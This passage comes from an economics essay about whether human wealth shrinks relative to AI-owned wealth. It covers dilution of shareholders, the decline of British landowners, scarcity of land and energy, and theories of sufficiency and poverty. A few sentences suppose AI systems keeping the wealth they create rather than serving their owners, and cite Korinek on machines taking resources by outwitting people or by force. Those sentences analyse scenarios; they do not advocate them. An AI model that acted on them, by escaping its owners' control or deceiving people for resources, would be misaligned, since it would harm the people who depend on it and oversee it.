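Humanity's share of wealth also depends on who receives the leaked value. When a human founder gets rich at the expense of older human fortunes, that share does not change. AI owners would leak value to newcomers too, some of whom might be human. If all owners leak value at the same rate, humanity's share settles at the fraction of leaked value that goes to humans. For example, if people found the firms that receive a tenth of the leaked value, humanity's share settles at 10% instead of falling to zero. Millidge's limit of zero therefore requires that AI systems eventually receive nearly all the leaked value and are free to keep it.

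An AI entrepreneur that works faithfully for a human owner keeps none of the wealth it creates. One critic of Millidge compared this to an industrial revolution in which most of the industrialists were devoted to enriching the aristocrats. Trammell and Patel similarly argue that new fortunes have so far limited the dominance of old ones because founders and early employees keep part of their firms, and that this turnover will end when the entrepreneurs are themselves "pieces of capital, owned and passed down". Full automation could thus increase the share of new wealth that goes to entrepreneurs instead of existing owners, or almost eliminate it, depending on whether people can build AI systems that reliably act for their owners.

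### How new firms dilute old shareholders

Financial economists have measured something close to Millidge's leak. *Displacement risk and asset returns* (Gârleanu, Kogan and Panageas, 2012) defines "displacement risk" as the danger that innovation will cut existing firms' profits and make older workers' skills less valuable. Older people cannot insure against this risk by sharing it with later generations, who will own many of the new firms.

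An investor who owns a slice of every company on the stock market will own a smaller part of the market as new companies join, unless she puts in fresh savings. Gârleanu, Panageas and colleagues (2015) explain in *Drifting apart* that she must sell some of her existing shares to buy her slice of each new company. The total dividends of American companies have grown about 2 percentage points a year faster than dividends per share in the S&P 500, largely because of new entrants. Bernstein and Arnott (2003), in *Earnings Growth*, found that the economy also grew about 2 percentage points a year faster than stock prices and dividends over the whole twentieth century.

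If an owner spends all her dividends and her share of total wealth shrinks by 2% a year, it halves in about 35 years. She can keep her share by reinvesting 2% of her wealth in new firms each year. Much of the decline may therefore reflect the ordinary cost of building new companies, which somebody's savings have to cover. Reinvesting does not recover the profit that founders and early backers make before anyone else can buy in.

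Still, in an economy that grows at 3% a year, 2 points would mean that new firms account for up to two-thirds of all growth. Millidge's guess of a 50% leak would be realistic if most of these firms' value went to founders, but the leak would be much smaller if most of it merely repaid the money invested in them. The 2% figure is consistent with both cases.

Existing companies also issue new shares, and the effect on their old owners depends on the price. Suppose a company worth $100 million sells $10 million of new shares at the market price. The old owners now own 91% of a company worth $110 million, so they have lost nothing. If the company instead gives the same shares to its managers, the old owners own 91% of a company worth $100 million and are $9 million poorer, unless the managers' work makes up the difference.

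*Earnings Growth* reports that in many countries during the twentieth century, new share issues almost always exceeded companies' repurchases of their own shares (buybacks). But according to MSCI's *Every Share Counts*, buybacks have exceeded new issues in the United States, Ireland and the Netherlands, while existing shareholders in Qatar, Saudi Arabia and China have faced persistent dilution.

Owning the firms that innovate does not give full protection either. Kogan, Papanikolaou and Stoffman (2018), in *Left Behind*, model an economy in which new ideas come from particular people, who can demand part of the profit. These innovators cannot sell shares in ideas they have not had yet, so nobody can buy a claim on that part of the profit in advance. Most of the financial gain goes to a small part of the population, and everyone else bears the cost as older equipment and methods lose value.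 An AI system could demand part of the profit in this way only if it were free to withhold its ideas or take them elsewhere.

Great wealth does not seem to help families much in keeping up with new fortunes. Gârleanu and Panageas (2022), in *Finance in a Time of Disruptive Growth*, followed the families on the *Forbes* list of billionaires in 2003. By 2016 their combined wealth had about doubled, but the total wealth of billionaires had quadrupled because so many new ones had appeared. The median family had done no better than the price of the S&P 500, although such families can buy into private firms and hire the best advisers. The comparison with all billionaires in 2016 somewhat exaggerates how far these families fell behind, because everyone on the 2016 list had to be a billionaire that year, whereas some families on the 2003 list had become billionaires through luck that did not last.

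### Whether people can buy the whole economy

Savers can index only the assets they can buy, and a growing part of American business is closed to ordinary savers. Trammell and Patel calculate that private firms' share of US corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% recently. The usual explanation is that more of a firm's value now lies in its technology and less in its equipment. Outsiders find technology hard to price, and publishing the details would make it less valuable to the firm. Large investors can investigate for themselves, so they will pay more than small investors who have to guess.

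Inequality could strengthen the trend away from stock market listings, because a company gains little from listing if the people a listing would reach own almost nothing. AI could reverse the trend by making technology easier to value or by pooling many small savings cheaply. Trammell and Patel leave open which effect will be stronger.

By June 2026 Patel and Trammell had begun to differ on whether ordinary people could still index the economy. On his podcast, Patel said that the Rockefellers' heirs might be trillionaires if they had been able to do so. He suggested that ordinary people could index the economy only briefly, from the invention of index funds until about five years earlier, as the largest gains moved into private companies. Trammell answered that private companies account for well under 20% of the market value of American companies, excluding tiny ones. He guessed that indexing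 would keep getting easier, partly because AI can do much of the work of meeting disclosure rules. He also expected OpenAI and Anthropic to go public soon.

Anthropic went public in November. According to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), it raised $81.3 billion, beating the record of $75 billion that SpaceX had set in June. Vanguard's *Anthropic's IPO puts index rules in the spotlight* (2026) explains that most major indexes can add a very large new company within 5 to 15 trading days. The S&P 500 requires such a company to wait at least 12 months and show a profit. Shortly before the listing, Business Standard's *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indexes* (2026) gave 11 December as the likely date for Anthropic's entry to the Russell 1000 and 21 December for the Nasdaq-100.

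Savers can therefore buy a leading AI company soon after it lists, but they can't buy much of it. Vanguard expected only 5% to 7% of Anthropic's shares to be available to the public at first, and index funds buy in proportion to the available shares. A fund that held 1% of the available shares would own 0.05% to 0.07% of the company. Savers also missed the company's earlier growth to an expected value of $1.0 trillion to $1.5 trillion, which went to founders, employees and early investors. Because these were people or human-owned firms, this didn't reduce humanity's share of wealth.

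Whether ordinary investors share in the gains from AI depends on which companies profit from it. Alex Imas compared two precedents on Patel's podcast. Electricity made its users rich rather than the power companies, while social media platforms kept most of the profit. If AI resembles electricity, every successful company will use it and an ordinary index fund will capture the gains. Imas thought freely available models could make this outcome more likely, as long as they stayed only six to nine months behind the best ones.

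*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026), which AI agents wrote apart from the preface, models the opposite case, in which households cannot buy the most valuable AI capital. In the model, a sudden leap in AI raises total consumption by 50% but halves the fraction that goes to households, so their consumption falls by 25%. Households buy shares in listed AI companies beforehand as partial insurance, which leaves out privately held capital. If they think the chance of such a leap is 1% a year, their demand raises the price of these shares, relative to dividends, to about twice that of other shares. Chen also suggests that government transfers could work where markets fail, because an economy that has grown explosively can afford even wasteful ones.

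None of these figures covers companies that AI systems own. The owners of such a company might never want to sell shares, especially after what Edhan and Hellman call breakaway, when the machine economy can pay for its own growth. Cheaper disclosure and trading, which Trammell may be right to expect, would help savers only if the owners wanted to raise money from them.

### Resources that nobody owns yet

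An index fund cannot hold a resource that has no owner, because there is no one to buy it from. Whoever claims it first gets it for the cost of reaching it, and everyone else's share of total wealth falls.

Most of the resources within reach of an advanced civilisation are in this position. Earth receives about one two-billionth of the Sun's light. If people owned all of that and AI systems built collectors in space that caught 1% of the rest, the AI systems would have some 20 million times as much sunlight as humanity without taking anything that belonged to humans.

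Patel's example is a von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from whatever material it finds. Each solar system it occupies supplies material for reaching others. If the law treated such a probe as a person that owned itself, its wealth could grow as fast as it expanded, without it buying anything from existing owners.

These resources are worth little now. Trammell and Patel put natural resources at about 5% of world income and think the share may stay low for a long time. They presume it will eventually approach 100%, once robot factories and solar panels fill the world and nothing else is scarce. First claims to natural resources could then matter more than all the wealth people had already accumulated.

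Existing law only partly settles who could make those claims. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim the Moon or other celestial bodies as territory, but a 2015 American law allows US citizens to own materials they extract there. Under such a rule, people could take part in the expansion by owning the companies that carry it out. Their share would start to fall if AI systems could make claims for themselves, or if people could no longer direct the companies they owned.

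The US government once distributed cheap claims to land on a large scale. Under the Homestead Act of 1862, settlers could get 160 acres for a small fee by farming the land for five years. The government treated this land as unowned, although Native Americans had lived on it. Railways and steamships then carried prairie grain to Europe at prices that few European farmers could match.

### What happened to British landowners

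An official survey in the 1870s showed that about 7,000 people owned roughly four-fifths of the land in the United Kingdom. Landowners dominated both Houses of Parliament. The historian W. D. Rubinstein found that they also made up more than half of the country's very richest people until about 1880. David Cannadine's *The Decline and Fall of the British Aristocracy* (1990) describes how they lost their lead in wealth, power and status over the following decades.

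The price of grain fell first. A quarter of wheat (eight bushels) cost about 55 shillings in the early 1870s and less than 23 shillings in 1894. *English Landed Society in the Nineteenth Century* (1963), F. M. L. Thompson's standard earlier history, put the average fall in English rents over this period at about a quarter. Rents fell much further in the corn-growing south-east than in the dairy and cattle country of the north-west. Land prices fell more than rents, because buyers no longer expected rents to recover. If the price of an estate dropped from 33 years' rent before the slump to 22 years' rent afterwards, and the rent itself fell by 26%, the estate would lose about half its value.

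Meanwhile, other kinds of wealth kept growing. The statisticians Robert Giffen and Josiah Stamp estimated national wealth for 1875 and 1914. Their figures cover all agricultural land, including land aristocrats did not own.

| | 1875 | 1914 |
|---|---|---|
| Agricultural land | about £2.0 billion | about £1.2 billion |
| All wealth in the United Kingdom | about £8.5 billion | about £14.3 billion |
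| Land's share | about 23% | about 8% |

Other wealth grew about 3 percentage points a year faster than land, compared with a gap of 20 points in the first worked example. Even if land had kept its full value of £2.0 billion, its share would have fallen to about 13%.

These estimates allow a rough separation of the causes. Suppose a family owned £1 million of average farmland in 1875 and neither bought nor sold any. By 1914 the land was worth about £600,000. One inheritance taxed at 8%, the top rate when the government introduced estate duty in 1894, would have taken £48,000 of that. To keep its share of national wealth, the family would have needed £1.68 million, about £1.13 million more than it had left. About 60% of this shortfall came from the growth of other people's wealth, 35% from the fall in the price of land and 4% from the tax.

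Up to 1914, then, dilution was the largest cause and taxation was almost irrelevant. But the fall in land prices is missing from Millidge's arithmetic, in which existing owners always become richer as newcomers overtake them. New farms in America reduced British land's share of world farmland, and by competing with British farms they also lowered the value of British land. Owners of old assets can lose absolute wealth in this way even when nobody takes anything from them and the economy as a whole is growing.

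The largest fortunes now came from business. When the shipowner Sir John Ellerman died in 1933, he left about £37 million, the largest estate recorded in Britain until then.

Landowners' political position also weakened. In 1909 the House of Lords, where hereditary landowners were still strong, rejected a budget that included new taxes on land. The Parliament Act of 1911 took away the Lords' power to block tax and spending bills and let them delay most other bills for only about two years. The extension of the vote in 1867 and 1884 had already weakened landowners, so falling land values alone cannot explain this defeat.

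Taxes became severe only afterwards. The top rate of estate duty reached 40% in 1919, 50% in 1930 and 80% in 1949. If an estate passes to an heir every 30 years, a duty of 8% reduces its growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year. A duty of 50% reduces it by 2.3 points and a duty of 80% by 5.4 points. A very large estate that paid 40% at one death and 80% at the next would keep only 12% of its value. Taxation was therefore probably the main cause of decline between 1919 and 1950 for the greatest families that paid in full. Many did not pay in full, because an owner could avoid the duty by giving the estate to his heir several years before he died.

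Some landowners had little chance to diversify in time. Many estates were under strict settlement, a legal arrangement that gave each heir the income for life but made the land hard to sell. Families used it to stop a reckless son from squandering the estate, and trusts in an automated economy might do the same. But strict settlement also tied families to farmland while better investments appeared elsewhere. The Settled Land Act of 1882 let the current holder sell, as long as the proceeds stayed in the settlement, but the slump had already begun by then.

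Thompson estimated that about a quarter of the land in England changed hands between 1918 and 1921. Later work by John Beckett and Michael Turner suggests that his figure was much too high. Either way, tenants bought many farms from their landlords. The share of farmland in England and Wales held by owner-occupiers rose from about 11% in 1914 to 36% in 1927.

Selling land did not by itself make a family poorer. Land often yielded 3% or 4% a year while government bonds paid 5%, so a seller could raise his income at once. Farm prices then collapsed in 1921, which made selling just beforehand look like a good decision. How well sellers did afterwards depended on how they used the money. The Duke of Bedford sold his Covent Garden estate in London and put part of the proceeds into Russian government bonds, which became worthless after the revolution. Families who bought British bonds did well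 while prices fell between the wars but lost heavily to inflation from the 1940s on.

The cost of bad investment is hard to separate from dilution. An aristocrat who held only farmland was diluted because he had not bought railways, mines and foreign shares. Part of the £680,000 of missed growth in the example therefore comes from failing to index. Another part reflects saving. National wealth grew partly because other people reinvested their profits, while many landowners spent their rents.

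### What the heirs kept

Many noble families are still rich, and critics of Millidge have cited them as a counterexample. The Grosvenor family still owns about 300 acres of Mayfair and Belgravia in central London. City land rose in value with the new economy, whereas most farmland did not. Thompson himself argued in lectures around 1990 that historians had exaggerated the collapse and that many landed families had survived it in comfort. Matthew Bond and Julien Morton studied the probate records of titled families from 1858 to 2018 and found that the families' wealth shrank for much of the twentieth century but recovered strongly after about 1980.

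A landed family can regain its old fortune and still hold a smaller share of the country's wealth than it once did. In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, Thomas Piketty estimates that farmland made up nearly two-thirds of British wealth in the eighteenth century and makes up less than 2% now. Millidge adds that even the heirs who lost most may live better than their ancestors, because they have modern medicine and can travel easily.

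The surviving dukes are also a misleading sample. In 1707 England and Scotland together had only 322 peers, most of them at the top of landed society. Later in the century Europe had perhaps 3 or 4 million nobles, about 2% of its people, and few of their descendants live on rents from land today. In Russia, the Bolsheviks abolished private landownership in 1917 and paid the owners nothing. The Soviet authorities seized large estates in eastern Germany in 1945, also without compensation. These owners lost their wealth through expropriation rather than dilution, so slow dilution with property rights intact, as in Britain before 1914, is only one of the ways a rich class has lost its position.

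The British aristocracy could also recover in a way that humanity may not be able to. Newly rich manufacturers and bankers bought country estates, accepted titles and married into old families. These marriages gave landed families some of the new capital they had failed to buy. When the Duke of Marlborough married the American heiress Consuelo Vanderbilt in 1895, for example, the settlement included $2.5 million of railway stock.

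## What human wealth can buy when land and energy are scarce

British landowners lost money because new farms abroad made land less scarce. In an automated economy, by contrast, machines might make most goods cheap while land and energy stayed limited. People with hundreds of times more money might then be able to buy less land and energy than before. Whether their absolute wealth had risen would depend on which goods one counted.

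### Robots and ballerinas

On Patel's podcast, Trammell illustrated the problem with robots and ballerinas. If one robot can turn into a hundred within a year, its owner earns a return of roughly 10,000%, counted in robots. The number of ballerinas stays the same, so the owner's return in ballet performances depends on how far the price of robots falls.

Suppose an investor owns 100 robots, and a robot costs as much as one ballet ticket this year. If a robot sells for 1.05 tickets next year, her robots will buy 105 tickets, a return of 5%. If a robot sells for half a ticket, they will buy only 50, and she will have lost half her wealth measured in performances.

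Trammell complained that too many economic models obscure this by treating output as a single good that people can either consume or turn into capital, one for one. The first worked example has the same problem, because human wealth grows 10% a year in it with no indication of what people have 10% more of.

Nobody knows how these prices will move. Trammell offered a pessimistic reading of Moore's law, the long-running trend toward cheaper computing. On this reading, people run out of valuable uses for computation so fast that its value halves every 18 months. Patel pointed out that the H100, an AI chip, cost more to rent in June 2026 than three years earlier, even though much better chips had come out. Smarter models had made each chip more useful. Imas added that robots might hold their value if next year's were new kinds of robot and not just more of the old ones.

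### Whose basket of goods

A price index combines many prices into one number. Statisticians choose a basket of goods, calculate its cost each year, and divide people's money by that cost to see how much the money can buy. The result depends on which goods they include.

Suppose that over some decades machine-made goods become 99% cheaper, land becomes ten times as expensive, and people's money wealth quadruples. At the start, humans divide their spending equally between machine-made goods and land, which stands for homes and food. AI systems spend 99% on machine-made goods and 1% on land. The human basket now costs five times as much as before, so people are a fifth poorer in what they can buy. The AI basket costs 89% less, so if AI systems' money wealth also quadruples, they can buy 36 times as much of it as before.

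This calculation assumes that people buy the same quantities as before, but most would buy more of whatever had become cheap. People are about 13 times richer by an index that instead holds each good's share of spending constant and lets the quantities change.

| What the money buys (start = 1) | Human basket | AI basket |
|---|---|---|
| Same quantities of each good | 0.8 | 36 |
| Same fraction of spending on each good | 13 | 373 |

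Which index is better for people depends on how well machine-made goods can replace land. Someone with a large garden might gladly give up half of it for a houseful of new inventions, but cheaper electronics do little for a person who can no longer afford to live anywhere.

In *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (2018), the economist Anton Korinek argues that the two baskets are already diverging. What humans consume takes more human labour to produce than what machines use, so the price of the machine basket falls faster. The economy therefore grows quickly and pays high real interest rates when measured against the machine basket, but grows slowly when measured against the human one. According to Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, Korinek estimated that the machine economy had grown at double-digit rates over the previous decade while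 the human one had almost stagnated. However, he counted companies such as Google and Facebook as artificial agents. People own those companies, so his estimate is evidence about the baskets, not about AI-owned wealth.

### A smaller share of a fixed supply

When a good is in fixed supply, a falling share of wealth can become an absolute loss. Suppose that all owners, human and AI, spend the same fraction f of their wealth on energy each year. Write H for human wealth, W for all wealth and E for the energy supply. Total spending on energy is f·W, and the price adjusts until that sum buys the whole supply:

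price of energy = f·W / E

energy people can buy = f·H / price = (H/W)·E

The fraction f cancels out, so people get the energy supply multiplied by the human share of wealth, whether everyone devotes 5% or 50% of their spending to energy.

In his conversation with Wiblin, Shulman puts human energy use at around 10^13 watts and the sunlight reaching the top of Earth's atmosphere at about 2 × 10^17 watts, some 20,000 times as much. If collectors capture all that sunlight and their owners sell the energy to the highest bidder, people can afford as much energy as they use today until their share of wealth falls below one part in 20,000. In the first worked example, this happens after about 64 years, when human wealth has grown about 600-fold but the price of energy has risen about 12 million-fold.

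| Years | Human-owned wealth (start = 1) | Human share | Energy people can buy (today's use = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7.4 | 26% | 5,200 |
| 40 | 55 | 0.6% | 127 |
| 50 | 148 | 0.09% | 17 |
| 60 | 403 | 0.01% | 2.3 |
| 70 | 1,097 | 0.002% | 0.3 |
| 80 | 2,981 | 0.0002% | 0.04 |

For most of this period people can buy far more energy than they use now. But the amount they can buy halves every three and a half years, so once it gets close to current use, it soon falls below it.

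The amount people can buy can shrink even if the supply grows. Once AI systems own nearly everything, that amount grows at roughly the supply's growth rate minus the growth gap. If the energy supply grew 10% a year and the gap stayed at 20 points, people could buy about 10% less energy each year.

How long people can afford today's energy use depends mainly on the gap in growth rates. If the gap were 2 points instead of 20, they could afford it for about 640 years. Other assumptions matter much less. Shulman thinks harvesting 5% or 10% of the sunlight is close to the most Earth can sustain, which shortens the time to between 49 and 53 years. People would gain about 12 years if they either spent ten times as large a fraction of their wealth on energy as AI owners did or had technology that let them live as they do now on a tenth of the energy.

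The date could come much sooner for land. Crops cover about a tenth of the world's land. If people had to bid for all their land in the same way, they could no longer afford that much after about 26 years, even though they would be 13 times richer than at the start. They would then depend on growing food in less space or making it in factories.

The assumption that everyone spends the same fraction may also be wrong. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, models an economy with one machine-made good and one good in fixed supply. Automation raises the rent on the fixed good only if the economy devotes fewer resources to the machine-made one. Suppose toys become a hundred times cheaper. If buyers already have nearly all the toys they want, they have money left over to bid for land, and rents rise. If they buy a thousand times as many toys, toy-making uses ten times as many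 resources as before, and rents fall. But in this model, making toys takes no land or energy. A data centre needs both, so demand for computing that kept growing would directly push up the price of energy.

### Machines as competitors for scarce factors

In Korinek's model, the number of machines also depends on what they can afford. It treats humans and machines as two kinds of entity that supply labour and use up output to maintain themselves and multiply. Korinek told the Darden School of Business that humans consume food and machines absorb electricity, "but the basic economic function is the same." Output depends on human labour, machine labour and a factor that nobody can produce more of, such as land or energy.

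Korinek then asks which combinations of human and machine populations the economy could sustain. Unproductive machines compete with people for resources, but more productive ones add enough output to support more people than could live without them. The outcome depends on who controls the resources. Machines could gain control through the market, by starting with some wealth, being more productive or being more patient, or outside it, by outwitting people or using force.

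He argues that the danger to humanity comes from the scarcity of factors that nobody can reproduce. He compares the result to the race Thomas Malthus described in 1798 between a growing population and a limited food supply. Here the growing population is the machines, and the Darden article describes the race ending with most people below subsistence. The human population could fall without starvation, because people might decide that they couldn't afford the space to raise children. A smaller population would have more wealth per person, but in the energy calculation above, halving the population would delay the loss by only three and a half years.

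Growiec and colleagues instead expect physical capital, including computers and robots, to be the bottleneck. In their model, it is the slowest-growing essential input, and its share of income rises toward 100%. Factories can always make more computers and robots, so anyone who owns some can reinvest and keep up. However, the model's only inputs are physical capital, human cognitive work and AI, so it can't show whether land or energy would become scarce.

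### Land and energy that people already own

People do not have to buy what they already own, and its rent rises with demand. Song's model gives an exact formula for how much this helps. Once buyers have paid for machine-made goods, suppose they spend a fraction d of what remains on the fixed good. Then

share of the good a group uses = (1 − d) × its share of other purchasing power + d × its share of the good's ownership

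People could maintain today's energy use by owning even a small share of the sunlight reaching Earth, provided that they keep it. Suppose d is 5% and people own 0.1% of the sunlight, but their other purchasing power is almost gone. They would use 5% of their share, or 0.005% of the total, which equals today's energy use, and rent out the rest to pay for everything else. If they owned 10% of the sunlight, they could use 100 times as much energy as today.

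Such a holding would also stop the human share of all wealth from falling to zero, because its value would rise with AI owners' demand. In the first worked example, human wealth grows only 10% a year while energy prices soar. That example therefore assumes that people own hardly any of the scarce resource or sell it along the way.

Human landowners might well sell to AIs. If an AI could earn more from a field than any farmer, it would offer the owner more than the field had ever been worth to her. An impatient owner would accept and be rich for a while. But if she invested the money in assets growing 10% a year while land prices rose 30% a year, she could never buy the field back. For this reason, Korinek's list of remedies includes a "human reservation" of restricted property rights.

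Most of the value of an ordinary house comes from the building or from being near other people, rather than from the land itself. Trammell and Patel observe that the price of the median American house, about $411,000, would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. They expect both buildings and proximity to other people to matter less in an automated economy. Quadrillionaires might bid for the world's most beautiful beach, but not for family homes around Kansas City.

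A quarter-acre plot is worth only about $230 at Montana prices, but it would be useful if energy became scarce. Averaged over day, night and the seasons, it receives very roughly 200 kilowatts of sunlight. Panels that converted a fifth of that would produce 40 kilowatts, enough for about 30 people at today's average energy use. Homeowners could therefore have much more secure access to energy than their share of wealth suggests, though tenants in a tower block would not. Much of the planet also has no human owner. Shulman notes that most of Earth's natural resources are in international waters, outside the territory of any state.

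Taxes on land could remove the protection that owning it gives. Economists have long favoured them because an owner can't respond by producing less land or moving it abroad. If the tax takes a fifth of the land's rental value, an owner can cover it by letting out a fifth of her land. If it takes the whole rental value, as followers of the nineteenth-century writer Henry George have proposed, she pays as much as a tenant would and is no better off for owning the land. Trammell and Patel note that the tax can't go higher than this, because nobody would then want to own land.

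Even a moderate land tax could force out a family that can't divide its plot. Suppose the land under a house would at first rent for 1% of the family's other income, and the tax takes a fifth of that rent. If the rent grows 30% a year and the family's other income grows 10%, the tax exceeds all of its other income after about 31 years, because the tax is based on what a data centre would pay for the land. The family could sell at a very high price, but every other plot would have become more expensive too. If the government shared the revenue equally among people, they could end up better off, so the effect of a land tax depends on who receives the money as well as on its rate.

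### More energy from space

Shulman estimates that the rest of the solar system has about 2 billion times Earth's solar energy and capacity to get rid of heat. If collectors captured all of it and people could bid for it on the same terms as AI systems, they could afford today's energy use for about 171 years instead of 64. The larger supply adds only 107 years because, with a gap of 20 points, each doubling offsets three and a half years of dilution. With a gap of 2 points, it would add more than a thousand years.

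Space could help people more by drawing AI systems away from Earth. Nearly all the energy that machines use becomes heat, which the planet has to radiate away, so Earth can hold only so much industry, whatever its power source. AI owners who wanted more would have to build elsewhere. Once they could do that cheaply, they would have little reason to pay high prices for land on Earth. The cost of energy in space would then limit what anyone would pay for energy on Earth, at least until the best sites in space were taken.

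The danger is greater before that point, because industry would probably expand on Earth first. If energy use grew 30% a year, it would rise from today's level to 5% of the sunlight that reaches Earth in about 23 years. People would therefore need to keep their land and energy while AI owners wanted both.

The speed of light limits expansion beyond the solar system. A civilisation that spread in all directions at that speed would reach a volume proportional to the cube of the time elapsed. After t years, this volume would be growing by 3/t a year, which is 3% after a century and 0.3% after a millennium. If people owned 95% of all wealth when the expansion began, and AI-owned wealth grew only 2 percentage points a year faster than theirs, the resources people could buy would start to shrink after about 200 years.

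### Five percent of income

Trammell and Patel take their 5% figure for natural resources from Eden and Kuruc's *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size* (2024). The figure covers fossil fuels, minerals, timber, cropland and pasture, whose share of world income has stayed below 5% with no clear trend over the past fifty years. Eden and Kuruc use about 3% in their main calculation. Trammell and Patel note that the figure would be much higher if it included urban land.

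If resources cost so little, people could outbid AI systems for the modest amounts they need, but only for a while. If AI owners devoted 5% of their spending to energy and people devoted all of theirs, people would get 20 times as much energy for a given share of wealth. That would postpone the date in the first worked example by 15 years but leave people with no money for anything else.

The share of income going to natural resources might also rise. Eden and Kuruc point out that this share has stayed flat since 1970, even though the world's capital and labour have grown much faster than its use of farmland, fresh water, timber and wild fish. They infer that the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily capital and labour can replace resources, is about 1. At that value, the resource share stays constant as resources become scarcer relative to capital and labour, while at any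 lower value it rises. Starting from 3%, their formula gives the following shares.

| Elasticity of substitution | Other inputs grow 1,000-fold relative to resources | Other inputs grow 1,000,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3% |
| 0.9 | 6% | 13% |
| 0.8 | 15% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 97% | almost 100% |

The first two rows are hard to tell apart with fifty years of data. If other inputs had tripled relative to resources, an elasticity of 0.9 would have raised the resource share from 3% to only about 3.4%, and swings in fossil fuel income could easily hide such a change. Eden and Kuruc studied whether a somewhat larger human population would be richer per person, and they say they have little confidence about much larger populations. An economy with trillions of robots would be far outside the range they studied. The 5% figure is good evidence that resources will not become the main cost soon,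 but weak evidence about an economy a million times larger.

### When growth stops

Wealth can grow faster than energy use if each watt produces more value. The first worked example depends heavily on this. After 64 years, total wealth is about 12 million times its starting level, but all the sunlight reaching Earth is only 20,000 times today's energy use. Even if the economy used all of it, each watt would have to support about 600 times as much wealth as it does now.

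Suppose instead that wealth could grow only as fast as energy use, and that nobody left Earth. Growth would end after about 43 years, when the economy was using all of Earth's sunlight. People would then own 0.35% of all wealth, enough to buy about 70 times as much energy as they use today. From then on, 0.35% of wealth would always buy 0.35% of a fixed energy supply, so the amount humanity owned could grow only if its share did, and nobody could gain unless somebody else lost.

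If shares of wealth stopped changing when growth stopped, people would stay 70 times richer in energy than they are now. If AI-owned wealth somehow kept outgrowing human wealth by 20 points a year, human wealth would have to shrink by about that much each year. It would return to today's level 21 years later, in year 64, as in the original calculation.

A gap that large would be hard to sustain without growth, because AI owners could gain only what people sold, gave up or lost by force. People who lived on the income from their resources and never sold any would keep their share. If those resources yielded 4% a year and people spent 5%, their holdings would shrink by about 1% a year. At that rate, the energy they could buy would take about 425 years to fall from 70 times today's use to today's level.

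## Human welfare and the wealth of others

Richer buyers can bid up the prices of land and energy, leaving people able to buy less. But suppose people have secured enough of both, and food, medicine and leisure cost them almost nothing, while AI systems own hundreds of times as much as they do. Whether that gap makes people worse off depends partly on what a good life consists of and partly on how people respond to others' wealth.

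### Having enough

In *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defended the doctrine of sufficiency, which holds that everyone should have enough and that, once everyone does, it makes no moral difference that some have more. He imagined ten people who each need five units of a medicine to survive, when only forty units exist. If each person received four units, all ten would die, but giving five units each to eight people could save those eight.

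Frankfurt thought that people who object to inequality are usually troubled by the poor having too little, rather than by inequality itself. He thought they rarely mind the gap between the comfortable and the very rich. He set the standard of "enough" well above survival. A person has enough money when she is, or could reasonably be, content with what she has, because more money would not cure whatever still makes her unhappy.

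Almost nobody disputes that everyone should have enough. The claim that nothing beyond that matters is controversial, and the medicine example doesn't establish it, because it concerns people who lack enough. Frankfurt accepted that inequality can have harmful effects, for instance on politics, and denied only that it is bad in itself.

Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, raised a problem for anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself. On that view, a disaster that reduced the better-off to everyone else's level would be in one way an improvement, even though nobody gained from it. Blinding the sighted would be in one way good, because it would make them equal to the blind. Parfit called this the Levelling Down Objection. Similarly, someone who values equality of wealth for its own sake would have to say that a solar storm was in one way good if it destroyed most AI-owned wealth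 and left human wealth and human lives exactly as they were.

Some egalitarians answer that equality is only one of their values, so they would still judge levelling down to be worse overall. Parfit (2012) replied that this does not answer the objection. A moral theory can reach the right overall verdict and still be wrong about which facts make an outcome better.

Egalitarians can appeal to another of Parfit's examples, a world whose two halves do not know of each other, perhaps because nobody has yet crossed the Atlantic. In one version, half the people have a welfare level of 100 and half have 200. In the other, everyone has 140. Many people prefer the second version, even though its average is lower. Envy and domination can't explain this preference, since neither half knows the other exists. Parfit suggested that people who prefer the second version may care about helping the worse off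 rather than about equality. On this "priority" view, how urgently a person needs help depends on how badly off she is, whatever anyone else has. He compared this to altitude: people high on a mountain find it hard to breathe, and would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down.

These views all compare how well lives go, and an AI system might have no welfare. If so, an egalitarian about welfare has no inequality between humans and AIs to object to, however wealthy the AIs are. If AI systems do have welfare and live far better than people, the egalitarian can object but also faces the Levelling Down Objection. The case that AI-owned wealth harms people is stronger if it rests on the effects of that wealth rather than on the inequality itself.

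### The rising cost of a decent life

The economist Amartya Sen described one such effect in *Poor, Relatively Speaking* (1983), where he distinguished between doing less well than others and doing absolutely less well because one has fallen behind them. His main example comes from Adam Smith, who observed in 1776 that even the poorest respectable person in England would be ashamed to appear in public without leather shoes. Such a person wants to avoid shame, not just to be less ashamed than others, and she needs leather shoes to do so because other people wear them.

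Sen argued that the standard of living consists of capabilities, the things a person is able to do or be. A bicycle is a commodity, being able to get around is a capability, and the pleasure of riding is distinct from both. A disabled person may own a bicycle without being able to get around on it. On this view, poverty is absolute in terms of capabilities but often relative in terms of commodities, because the same capability requires more goods in a richer society.

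Shame is only one way that other people's wealth can make a person worse off. It can also create practical disadvantages, even for someone who envies nobody. A child may need a television to keep up with schoolwork if the school assumes that every home has one. Where most families own cars, bus services may be so poor that a family without a car is stranded, though it might have managed well in a poorer country. Once most homes have refrigerators, shops change how they sell food, which makes life harder for people without one.

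Sen and Frankfurt can therefore both be right. Having enough may be what matters, but the money needed to have enough can rise with other people's wealth. Mark Peacock develops Sen's view to describe the "affluent poor", people who have plenty of goods but still lack a basic social capability.

But Sen did not think that everyone who has less than others is poor. He wrote that it would be absurd to call a man poor because he could buy only one Cadillac a day when his neighbours could buy two. AI-owned wealth would make people poor in his sense only if it deprived them of a capability. It is unlikely to do this through shame, since people feel shame mainly in front of other people, whose clothes and homes will depend on human wealth.

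The car example is more worrying. If nearly all the customers of banks and transport networks were machines, those businesses might stop serving people in person, and people would need AI agents to do ordinary errands. The agents would be a new necessity, though probably a cheap one. People would lose capabilities this way only if the cost of such necessities grew faster than their wealth for a long time.

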